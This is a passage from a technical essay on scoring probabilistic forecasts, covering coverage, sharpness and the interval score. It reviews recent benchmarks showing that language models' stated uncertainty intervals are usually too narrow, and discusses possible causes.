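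Considering sharpness as well deals well with the climatological forecaster, whose 90% intervals in the simulation were 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster. But if sharpness is needed too, coverage alone cannot rank forecasters, even for people who put coverage first.

### Errors that cancel out

A PIT histogram can be flat even when every individual forecast is wrong. Hamill invented a forecaster to show this, and Gneiting and colleagues included a version in their simulation. A master forecaster gives each task at random to one of three students. All three know the true distribution, a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but one states a centre 0.5 too high, another states a centre 0.5 too low, and the third states the right centre but a standard deviation of 1.3.

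The 90% intervals of the two students with the wrong centre contain the outcome about 86% of the time, and those of the student with the wrong width about 97%. The average is 89.5%, which matches the simulation. Coverage at other levels is almost as close to nominal, and the histogram looks flat. However, the log score is worse for Hamill's forecaster (1.52 nats) than for the ideal one (1.41 nats).

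Hamill also warns that a U-shaped histogram, which usually means that the distributions are too narrow, can come from best guesses that are too high in some situations and too low in others. Suppose a model states the correct standard deviation of 1, but its centre is 1 unit too high for half of the questions and 1 unit too low for the rest. Its 95% intervals then contain the true value only 83% of the time. Widening them would fix the coverage, but if the direction of the error depends on something known, such as the country in the question, it is much better to correct the centres.

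### Hard questions and easy questions

Intervals can also have the right average coverage while being too narrow for hard questions and too wide for easy ones. Suppose a model estimates changes in countries' smoking rates. Its errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for half of the countries and 10 points for the other half, where few data exist. If it states an interval of 16.4 points either side of every best guess, the intervals contain practically all true values for the well-documented countries and 90% for the others. The average is 95%, but intervals with 95% coverage in each group would extend 2.0 points either side for the well-documented countries and 19.6 for the others.

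*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses 95% intervals to tell each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still contain the outcome 95% of the time overall. This would happen if 4% of patients were under 25 and the intervals were right for 99% of everyone else.

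The young patient wants *conditional coverage*, which means that the interval contains the truth with 95% probability given everything known about the case. Average, or marginal, coverage only requires 95% over all patients together.

The difference also limits the sharpness principle. Gneiting and colleagues show that a forecaster can be calibrated on average at every level but still be sharper than the ideal forecaster. With the error sizes from the smoking example, a model could state 50% intervals of 2.6 points either side for the poorly documented countries and 1.3 for the others. These would contain the truth 20% and 80% of the time respectively, which averages 50%. Correct 50% intervals would extend 6.7 and 0.7 points either side, about twice as wide on average. Someone who chose the sharpest model with correct average coverage would therefore choose the misleading intervals.

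Without assumptions about the data, a method that guarantees conditional coverage, the natural alternative, must produce intervals of infinite expected length for almost every case, except where exactly the same case has a positive probability of recurring. Barber and colleagues restate this result, which comes from Vovk and from Lei and Wasserman. It holds because when cases differ in continuous features, such as age or blood pressure, no earlier case exactly matches the new one. Outcomes might behave quite differently at that point, and only an unlimited interval is sure to cover them.

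Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Giving everyone a 99.5% interval achieves this, because even if all the misses (0.5% of cases) fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. For a bell curve, these intervals are 43% wider than 95% ones. Barber and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can do essentially better if it must guarantee coverage in every possible group of this kind. More useful guarantees are possible for a limited set of groups, such as patients similar to the one being treated, or if one assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the features.

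This result is about guarantees, and researchers can still look for failures. The simplest check is to compute coverage separately for groups of questions, but each group needs enough cases. Another is to group the intervals by width, but this doesn't help if a model gives every interval the same width. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, propose training a classifier, a program that predicts from the features of each case how likely the interval is to contain the truth. If conditional coverage is correct, no classifier can do better than predicting 95% for every case. If one does better on cases held out from its training, some intervals are less reliable than others, and the size of its advantage gives a cautious estimate of the difference. One of their illustrations uses intervals from conformal prediction, a method that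 guarantees average coverage. The coverage for individual cases was still off by an estimated 7.6 percentage points on average.

### Charging for width

Defenders of coverage can answer the objection about useless wide intervals with a score that counts both width and misses. The *interval score*, which goes back at least to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, does this for an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α:

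interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d,

where d is zero if the interval contains the true value and otherwise the distance from the true value to the nearer end. Lower is better. For 95% intervals, α is 0.05 and each unit of distance costs 40.

In the worked example, the true correlation was 0.2 and the narrow distribution's interval ran from 0.30 to 0.70. The interval is 0.4 wide and misses the true value by 0.1, so it scores 0.4 + 40 × 0.1 = 4.4. The wide distribution, cut off at −1 and 1, had an interval from −0.30 to 0.95, which contains the true value, so it scores its width, 1.25. The uniform baseline scores 1.9. Unlike coverage, the interval score distinguishes a miss of 0.1, which adds 4, from a miss of 1.0, which would add 40.

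The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Moving the upper end outwards by a small step always adds the step's length to the score, and subtracts 2/α times that length if the true value lies beyond. These changes cancel on average when the probability of a value beyond the end is α/2, or 2.5%. The same holds for the lower end, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles they believe in.

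The score separates all five of the constructed forecasters, including the three with perfect coverage:

| Forecaster | Coverage of 95% intervals | Width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 95% | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Climatological | 95% | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Narrow | 67% | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Reversed | 95% | 8.8 | 10.5 |
| Wide | nearly 100% | 13.9 | 13.9 |

It also gives better scores to intervals whose widths suit the question. In the smoking example, stating 16.4 points either side for every country has an expected score of 41, compared with 26 for the correct intervals (lower is better). The correct 50% intervals also score better than the misleadingly sharp ones, though by a smaller margin, with 14.0 compared with 15.4.

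But ranking forecasters by the interval score means no longer putting coverage strictly first. The narrow forecaster, whose 95% intervals miss the true value a third of the time, ranks above the reversed one, whose intervals miss it exactly as often as stated. Someone who puts coverage first would have to use the score only to compare forecasters who have already passed a coverage test. The score is also in the unit of the quantity being forecast, so averaging it over silver deficits and smoking rates makes no sense without rescaling, whereas coverage has no unit and can be averaged over any mixture of questions.

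### Widths that ignore what the model knows

Sign accuracy, information content and average coverage do not take into account what each question was about. Suppose someone shuffled the country names in the smoking model's record of stated distributions and true values. All three measures would stay the same, as would the PIT histogram and the average interval score. But a user could have learned from the original record that the intervals were too narrow for poorly documented countries, and could not learn this from the shuffled one. Information content improves if a model adapts its widths to the question, but a single average does not show how much better it could have been.

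There is good evidence that GPT-4o's stated widths had this fault. Gong and Castro Fernandez named 50 pairs of columns with random strings, so GPT-4o could know nothing about them. It still gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 46 of these pairs, as it did for most pairs with meaningful names.

The calibrated prior does not solve this, because its kernel width is fixed at 0.4. If the token probabilities for a meaningless pair centre closely on zero, the prior's 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.75. In a collection with evenly spread correlations, that interval would contain only about 75% of the true values, compared with 89.2% on the benchmark. This weakness could not show up on the benchmark, which leaves out the Kaggle columns with uninformative names.

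## How often the stated intervals of current models contain the truth

GPT-4o's written 95% intervals contained the true correlation 49.1% of the time, but that figure comes from one 2024 model and one kind of question. Four benchmarks from October 2025 to April 2026 tested more than twenty models on other questions, about salaries, disease rates, company funding, orders of magnitude and events in the news. In nearly all cases, the intervals contained the truth less often than their nominal level. The shortfall ranges from 11 to 86 percentage points, and much of that variation comes from the questions rather than the models.

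### Statistics that nobody has published

Renda and colleagues published a benchmark in October 2025. They wanted questions that a model could reason about but probably couldn't answer from memory. They took a large data set, chose up to three conditions at random, and averaged over the rows that met them. One statistic is the mean weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Each added condition had to shift the average by at least 5%. This produced 178 statistics: 43 on jobs from the website Glassdoor, 61 on companies from the financial database PitchBook, and 74 on health from NHANES, a US survey that includes medical examinations.

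Renda and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and two versions of Meta's Llama. They plot the share of true values within a given number of stated standard deviations of the mean, rather than coverage at one nominal level. For a normal distribution, 80% of true values should lie within 1.28 standard deviations. On the finance data, even the best models needed about three to reach 80%, so a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, would have contained fewer than 80% of the true values. On the health and jobs data, two were enough to reach 80%. They conclude that the models were overconfident about finance and health and underconfident about jobs.

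The underconfident distributions were poor estimates. On the jobs data, every model had a worse continuous ranked probability score (lower is better) than an estimate from five randomly chosen job postings. The score of the best model, o4-mini, was 2.4 times that of the five-posting estimate. On the finance data the ratio was about 1, probably only because a sample of five companies gives a poor estimate of average funding when a few companies raise enormous sums.

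The models' stated uncertainty was also a weak guide to their error. On the health data, they tended to state wider distributions for statistics they estimated less accurately. On the other two data sets this relationship was unreliable, so a user could not have used the widths to identify the more reliable estimates.

Hobor and colleagues (April 2026) asked eleven models for similar statistics, but had them state each one as a value with a 95% interval. Their 400 questions come equally from Glassdoor, NHANES, NCD-RisC (an international collection of health statistics) and a personality survey. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44% across all models and settings. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. GPT-5.2 reached 20.0%, and a smaller model in the GPT-5 family 14.8%.

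Larger models' intervals contained the truth more often, but their better guesses alone could account for much of the difference. Opus's median error was about 23% of the true value, and Haiku's was about 90%. An interval around a guess that is off by 90% has to be very wide to contain the truth, so the higher coverage doesn't show that larger models judge their own uncertainty better.

Many of the bad guesses in this study were too low. On the questions about percentages in the health survey, the median guess was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. The models came closer than a constant guess of 50% in 97.5% of cases for conditions that affect fewer than 20% of people, but in only 57.8% of cases for conditions that affect more than half. Renda and colleagues found that estimates tended to be too high in all three of their data sets, one of which was the same health survey. More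 than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the stated distributions. Both findings can be right because the two sets of statistics differ, with one including average weights and cholesterol levels and the other only percentages. But shifting a model's health estimates upwards to correct the bias in the first study would make the estimates in the second worse.

### Powers of ten

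Epstein and colleagues (October 2025) tested small, cheap commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of xAI's Grok. They used 500 test questions whose answers are whole powers of ten, taken from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. The models' nominal 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time on average.

Coverage barely changed with the level requested. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the truth 63% of the time at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, although 99% intervals should miss only a tenth as often as 90% intervals. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences are hardly more than chance would produce.

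If anything, the whole-number format should have raised coverage, because a forecaster who can only include or exclude whole powers of ten will usually have to include more probability than the nominal level requires.

Mistakes in the answer key would generally have the opposite effect, making models look more overconfident than they are. The key gives 13 as the exponent for the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. The state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny's is about 2.9 square centimetres, so the number is roughly 4 × 10¹⁴, and the exponent should be 14. The benchmark would have counted a correct answer of "14 to 15" as a miss. One wrong answer among four printed examples doesn't establish how common such mistakes are.

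### Numbers in the news

Coverage is highest on forecasting questions. Qin and Andriushchenko (April 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 questions whose answers were reported in news articles between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models had finished training on text. In the main setting, a model could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles before it stated a 90% interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the answer most often, 79.1% of the time. Grok 4 reached 76.4% and GPT-5.4 75.3%. The lowest figures were 62.7% for GLM-4.7 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company.

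Coverage fell as the true values grew. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and for several models less than 50%. A smaller comparison tested three models at nominal levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. Their intervals widened with the level, unlike those of GPT-4o-mini, but by too little, so the shortfall was largest at 95%.

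Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of the end points and the true value so that they can average the interval score over quantities in different units, such as deaths and dollars. An interval whose upper end is twice its lower end then receives a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, for its width. Missing the true value by a factor of two adds 20 times as much, 13.9. GPT-5.4's average score was 7.3. Width alone would produce that score only if the upper ends were about 1,500 times the lower ends, so most of the penalty must come from misses.

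This score ranks the models differently from coverage. GPT-5.1's intervals contained the truth slightly less often than GPT-5.4's (74.6% against 75.3%, a difference well within chance), but its score was clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 68.0% and had a fairly poor score, because many of its intervals missed the truth despite being wide. Sonnet's best guesses need at least as much attention as the width of its intervals, but its coverage alone doesn't show this.

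Qin and Andriushchenko also report that all eleven models stated wider intervals where their errors were larger, which would be more encouraging than the weak link that Renda and colleagues found. Their evidence is less convincing because they divide both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model states 90 to 110 for two questions whose true values are 100 and 10. The relative width is 0.2 for the first question and 2 for the second, so the model seems to have widened the interval that misses the true value tenfold, although the two intervals are identical.

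### Models released since mid-2026

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested newer models. The benchmark dates from July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were added later. The model gets a short story about how some variables influence each other and a table of data, and it can write and run code. Many tasks ask for the effect of one variable on another with a 95% interval. A hidden mathematical model generates the data, so the true effect is known exactly. These intervals test a somewhat different skill because they come from data analysis rather than from what a model remembers about the world.

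Across twelve models, 39% of 2,231 stated intervals contained the truth. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 46%. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 had the highest coverage, and GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B had the lowest. On the harder of the benchmark's two exams, Astra had the best record on questions with a right or wrong answer but ranked fourth overall because its intervals were weak.

The quality of the data mattered more than the choice of model. When the table contained the variables themselves, 79% of intervals contained the true effect, compared with only 29% when very noisy measurements replaced some of the variables. In nearly all the failed analyses that Leban and colleagues examined, the model had calculated its interval with a textbook formula or by recomputing the estimate on random resamples of the rows, but successful analyses used these methods about as often. Such intervals account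 for chance variation in which rows are in the table, but can easily leave out the error from reconstructing a badly measured variable.

Leban and colleagues classify 72% of the intervals that missed the truth as well centred but too narrow. These intervals would typically have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true value. However, the paper's test of centring is lenient when effects are small, because it divides the error by one plus the size of the effect. In one task the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. That estimate is 86% too small, but it counts as acceptable because its relative error on this measure is only 0.09. The 72% therefore includes cases where the model wrongly found almost no effect, which are poor estimates rather than good ones with narrow intervals.

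Recent models also state narrow intervals when they have no data to analyse. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, October 2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to forecast how a planned change to a machine learning experiment would alter its result. On 144 cases from 24 public prediction tasks, the model's 80% intervals contained the outcome 51.4% of the time. Adding a structured explanation of why the change should work made the intervals 21% wider but did not raise coverage, which was 49.3%.

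Claude Opus 4.7 shows one clearer sign of improvement over GPT-4o, which stated narrow distributions even for columns with meaningless names. When Zou and Liu (November 2026) hid the names of the variables in a regression, Opus 4.7 always stated a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is a reasonable prior for a standardised coefficient when nothing else is known about it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also centred its priors near zero, but mostly with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5. Hidden names are probably the easy case, though, since coverage with the names visible could be as low as 10%.

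### Why the figures differ so much

The coverage figures are not directly comparable because the nominal levels differ. One way to compare them is to calculate how much wider the intervals would have to be to reach their nominal coverage. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, this factor can be calculated from the nominal and actual coverage. For example, a 90% interval should extend 1.645 standard deviations of the error on either side of its centre, but one with 79.1% coverage extends only 1.256, so it needs to be 1.3 times as wide.

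| Study | Model | Nominal level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Castro Fernandez, June 2025 | GPT-4o | 95% | 49.1% | 3.0 times |
| Epstein and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% | 1.8 times |
| Epstein and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% | 2.8 times |
| Hobor and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 9.5% | 16 times |
| Hobor and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 42.6% | 3.5 times |
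| Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, without searching | 90% | 65% to 73% | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
| Leban and colleagues, July 2026, since revised | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% | 3.2 times |
| Ning and colleagues, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 51.4% | 1.8 times |

The factors are rough, since real errors are rarely normal and often lean in one direction. But this roughness is unlikely to explain the difference between the two rows for Claude Opus 4.5. In two studies from the same month, the model needed intervals about three and a half times as wide on population statistics and about one and a half times as wide on forecasts. The changes by date in the table are therefore much more likely to reflect different questions than models becoming better calibrated until April 2026 and then getting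 worse.

Differences in difficulty are probably the largest cause of this variation in coverage between question sets. If a model's 95% intervals are calibrated on one set of questions, and it gives equally wide intervals on another set where its errors are twice as large, coverage falls to 67%. If the errors are four times as large, coverage falls to 38%.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this by varying only the difficulty of the question. They gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and minimum age, and asked for the age at death and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. On the easiest questions they were underconfident. People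 are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it is too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high. The models differed greatly in how well they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 stated almost the same confidence however hard the question was, while Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted well.

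The studies also differ in whether a model could already know or look up the answer. Renda et al. and Hobor et al. chose statistics that are unlikely to appear in print. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer from known facts, but at least two of their three printed examples are of that kind. One asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide by 2035, which they had set at 300 billion dollars a year at the Baku summit in November 2024. Another asks for the confirmed deaths in the Air India crash of June 2025, and news reports gave the final figure of 260 by July. A model that knows or finds such a number can state a narrow interval and be right. Even for true forecasts, last year's figure is usually a good starting point, but a model has no similar starting point for a statistic such as the weight of diabetics on antidepressants.

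The true values can be imprecise. If 40% of 500 respondents have some condition, the figure for the whole population could easily be 2 points higher or lower. If a model stated a perfectly calibrated 95% interval for the population figure, based on uncertainty of the same size, that interval would contain the survey figure only 83% of the time. This sampling error matters for a model that is nearly as accurate as the survey. It explains little of the result for Claude Opus 4.5, whose typical error of 23% would be about 9 points on a true value of 40%.

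Some models don't answer every question. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave no valid answer to 21.5% of questions at its lowest reasoning setting, and its median log-likelihood penalty on the rest was 4.4. At the highest setting it answered every question, and the median penalty was 130. With a small reasoning allowance, DeepSeek-Reasoner failed on 88.8% of questions because it used up the allowance before writing an answer. Its median error on the few it completed was 5.9%, compared with about 25% with a larger allowance. Hobor and colleagues attribute these differences to the remaining questions being easier. Most of the invalid answers in the study were refusals or requests for clarification, which are often the right response to a question such as how many Germans are "extremely high" in conscientiousness. But leaving them out of a coverage figure makes a model that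 declines the hard questions look better than one that tries them all.

### Which benchmarks report all three measures

Of these studies, only the one by Gong and Castro Fernandez reports sign accuracy, information content and coverage together, and its results are for GPT-4o. The four benchmarks from 2025 and early 2026 leave out sign accuracy, which is reasonable because salaries, prevalences and death tolls can't be negative.

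Hobor and colleagues report a log-likelihood alongside coverage, but it is not comparable to the 0.27 nats of the calibrated prior. For percentages they use a binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of "yes" answers among a given number of people. The percentage and the number of people determine its width, so the interval that the model stated seems not to affect the score. The penalty also grows with the size of the survey. For a guess of 18% when the truth is 40%, it is about 136 nats with 1,000 respondents and about 69 with 500, although the guess is equally bad.

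The newer studies come closer, because they ask about changes and effects, which have a sign. Leban and colleagues grade direction, coverage and an interval score, but they ask for the sign in separate tasks, so one can't check whether the intervals were wide when the sign was wrong. Ning and colleagues score every forecast on all three and leave out only the density. Only their direction scores show that DeepSeek V4 Pro got the direction of the change right hardly more often than a forecaster who always predicts an improvement. Wider intervals would therefore have corrected its coverage without helping it tell which experiments would work.

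## Whether intervals are narrow because of the model or because of how it is asked

There are two main explanations for narrow intervals. The model may have no reliable information about how wrong its guesses tend to be. Rewording the question won't help then, and someone has to retrain the model or measure its errors on questions with known answers. Or the model may have that information but not use it when asked, as is usual, for a standard deviation or a 95% interval. In that case, a better question should fix the widths at once.

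### What GPT-4o's standard deviation of 0.1 measured

The clearest sign of a misunderstood question comes from the correlation study. GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74% of the pairs, and for 46 of the 50 with meaningless names. Gong and Castro Fernandez suspected that it was stating a textbook quantity. If two variables are unrelated and someone computes their correlation from n observations, the result varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of

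1 / √(n − 1),

which is almost exactly 0.1 when n is 100. They asked GPT-4o in 50 cases what sample size it was assuming, and it answered 100 every time.

This quantity is sampling error, the amount by which a measured correlation would vary across different sets of 100 observations from the same source. Gong and Castro Fernandez wanted to know how far GPT-4o's guess might be from the correlation in the table, which depends mostly on what information the model lacks. In their example, the correlation between altitude and precipitation might be 0.7 in the United States and 0.6 in Germany. Unless the model is told which country the table covers, it can't determine which figure applies. A better description of the table would reduce this uncertainty, but more rows would not. Meaningless column names give the model no information about the correlation. If all correlations from −1 to 1 are equally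 likely, the right standard deviation is 0.58, nearly six times what GPT-4o stated.

The prompt probably contributed to the confusion. It asked for the standard deviation "as a measure of uncertainty" without specifying which uncertainty.

The model's answer about sample size is weak evidence, though, because a model asked for a sample size is likely to give a round number such as 100. The formula above also holds only when the true correlation is zero. For a correlation r, the sampling error is roughly (1 − r²) / √(n − 1), or 0.05 when r is 0.7 and n is 100. If GPT-4o had been calculating sampling error, it should have stated smaller values for stronger correlations. It gave 0.1 for three quarters of a benchmark in which strong correlations are as common as weak ones, which looks more like a habit than a calculation, and clearer wording might not change it. The obvious test is to ask the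 model how far its guess is likely to be from the value in this particular table, but Gong and Castro Fernandez do not report trying it.

The same misreading could affect other studies. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval" around survey percentages, and pollsters use that phrase for sampling error. For a result of 40% among 1,000 respondents, that interval runs from 37% to 43%. A model that took the request this way would state an interval of three points either side of its guess, even though the guess is often off by nine points. By contrast, Qin and Andriushchenko's search prompt described the model as a calibrated forecaster and included an instruction to give wide intervals if it found no relevant articles. Some of the difference in coverage between the two studies may therefore come from the wording.

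### Rewording the question

To test whether the form of the question matters, Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for the parameters of a distribution, five quantiles, or a mean and standard deviation. The last two prompts also told the model to list what it knew, note the limits of that information, consider edge cases and explain what the spread implied about its certainty. The researchers also varied the system prompt (the general instructions that precede a question) and the temperature or reasoning effort. None of these changes made a consequential difference to accuracy or calibration.

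This counts against the idea that careful instructions are enough, but it doesn't rule out a misunderstanding like GPT-4o's. The prompts warn the model against mistaking variation between individuals for uncertainty about the average, which would usually make its distributions too wide, but not against stating the sampling error of a large survey, which would make them too narrow. The benchmark also has only 178 questions, so a seven-point change in coverage could easily go undetected.

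Qin and Andriushchenko found a gain of about that size from naming the nominal level, using 1,000 questions. GPT-5.4's prediction intervals contained the answer 68.2% of the time when they didn't give a level and 75.3% of the time when they asked for a 90% interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, coverage rose from 67.0% to 73.6%. Both models' average interval scores, for which lower is better, fell by about a third.

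Naming the level is worth doing, but the gain doesn't show that the original question caused the overconfidence. Intervals with no stated level aren't wrong if they contain the truth 68% of the time, because the model had no target to meet. When the level was named, GPT-5.4 fell 15 points short of it. If the errors are normally distributed and only the widths changed, its intervals became about 16% wider but needed to be about 65% wider to reach the target.

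A different response format can change stated probabilities more than this. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking models for a single probability with asking them for five candidate probabilities, each with a weight. In all 15 setups, which included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the second format made answers at the extreme ends of the scale less common, by 7 to 39 percentage points. The questions were about everyday scenes and had no true probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the less extreme answers were better calibrated. Jhang does cite work by Haran and colleagues (2010), who found that people are less overconfident when they have to assign a probability to every interval across the full range of values.

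Less confident answers are not necessarily more informative. In tests of 30 models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompt wording mostly raised or lowered stated confidence overall. Stated confidence was only weakly related to confidence computed from token probabilities. The tasks were mostly classification, but the same could happen with intervals. A prompt that makes every interval wider will raise coverage without helping the user tell which best guesses are likely to be wrong.

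### Using token probabilities instead

Token probabilities avoid the request for a standard deviation or an interval altogether. If that request is the problem, they should give better distributions.

Using token probabilities raised coverage on the powers-of-ten puzzles. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with only an exponent, took the 20 most likely first tokens, and rescaled the probabilities of the exponents among them to sum to 1. They then collected exponents, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passed the nominal level.

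| Nominal level | Coverage, written intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, written intervals | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage gains of 22 to 30 points are much larger than the gain from naming the level. But at the 90% level the interval score got worse, so the added width or the size of the remaining misses outweighed the extra coverage. At the 99% level, the intervals still missed ten times as often as they should.

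The two methods differ in more than the source of the uncertainty. The prompt for written intervals allowed brief reasoning first, whereas the other method used the first token of an answer given without any. Epstein and colleagues also describe using 500 training questions to choose a temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens all the probabilities at once, but elsewhere they write that the method needs no training questions. If they did flatten the probabilities to suit known answers, part of the gain came from that later correction, and GPT-4o-mini's raw probabilities were less well calibrated than they appear in the table.

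The correlation study gives better evidence about raw probabilities, and it suggests that the intervals are narrow because of the model. With the standard smoothing width, intervals built from GPT-4o's token probabilities contained the true correlation 59.9% of the time, compared with 49.1% for intervals based on the standard deviations it wrote. The prompt used to get the token probabilities asked only for a correlation, so GPT-4o can't have misunderstood a question about uncertainty.

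Gong and Castro Fernandez put some of the blame on the bell curve, because their chi-square test rejected the normal shape for all but one pair. The test compares each candidate's token probability pⱼ with the probability qⱼ that a fitted bell curve gives it:

χ² = M × Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² / qⱼ.

M is the assumed number of draws, and the choice of 1,000 can decide the result. Suppose the token probabilities are 5%, 15%, 45%, 25% and 10% for correlations of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which most people would call roughly bell-shaped. χ² is then 39 with M at 1,000 and 3.9 with M at 100. The threshold for rejection is between 6 and 9.5, depending on how the test allows for the fitted mean and standard deviation, so the test rejects the normal shape when M is 1,000 but not when it is 100. In any case, the shape can't explain why GPT-4o's distributions were too narrow, because a bell curve can have any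 width.

Research on multiple-choice questions is more favourable to token probabilities. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that they were the best calibrated of four measures, followed by agreement between repeated answers, confidence expressed in words, and confidence stated as a number. They also found that instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, worsened the calibration of the token-based and agreement-based measures. GPT-4o has had such training, so its token probabilities may be narrower than those of the model it was built from. If so, the fault is in the model but arose late in training. The effect of instruction tuning on stated confidence is unsettled, because Terranova and colleagues found that it improved calibration, while *When Linguistic and Internal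 Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found worse calibration in instruction-tuned models.

### Information that does not reach the answer

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models have unused information about their own errors. Miao and Ungar tested three small open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. They had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts from the activations how often the model will be right. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with its actual accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

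A second formula predicted the model's stated confidence. The two formulas used almost unrelated combinations of activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). In a related comparison, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned (up to 0.26) when the model only rated its confidence, but opposed (as low as −0.63) when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the knowledge but fails to express it.

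This only partly supports the second explanation. The formula needed known answers to find the signal, so the experiment doesn't show that a better question would have revealed the signal. A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones also doesn't indicate how far off a number is likely to be. Piskorz and colleagues worked with numbers, but they predicted the spread of the model's own answers, which can be much narrower than its errors.

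The forecasting benchmark contains a similar hint. Across all models, the 90% intervals contained the answer about 86% of the time when a model finished after one round of searching, but only about 65% when it took five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the models searched longer on harder questions. If so, the models could have used the number of rounds as a sign of difficulty, but they did not widen their intervals enough on the harder questions.

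### The truncation hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues propose a mechanism for overconfidence, which they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that a model can infer a complete distribution for the answer, but that any single reply uses only one stretch of it, containing a share β of the total probability. The stretch starts at a random place. The model then states an interval for that stretch as if nothing lay outside it. If the complete distribution is calibrated, it follows that

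coverage = β × nominal level.

With β at 0.65, coverage would be 59% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's written intervals had coverage of 63%, 59% and 64%, which is a fairly good fit. The hypothesis fits better than the simpler idea that all the intervals are too narrow by the same factor, because a factor that gave 63% coverage at the 90% level would give 84% at the 99% level. But a model that always gave the same interval, whatever level was requested, would fit just as well.

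The hypothesis does make a prediction that would help to decide between them. If each reply uses a different stretch, the stated end points should vary from one reply to the next, and in a way that allows a correction. Let the nominal level be 1 − α. The share of the complete distribution below the stated lower end is then equally likely to be anywhere from αβ/2 to αβ/2 + (1 − β). The α/2 quantile of that share is

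αβ/2 + (α/2) × (1 − β) = α/2,

which no longer depends on β. So someone who asks for a 90% interval many times, and takes the 5% quantile of all the lower ends and the 95% quantile of all the upper ends, should get a correct 90% interval. Epstein and colleagues prove this but do not report the coverage of intervals built this way. If the prediction held, the fault would lie in how the model processes each question. Rewording the question would not cure it, but asking many times would.

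### Reasoning effort and search

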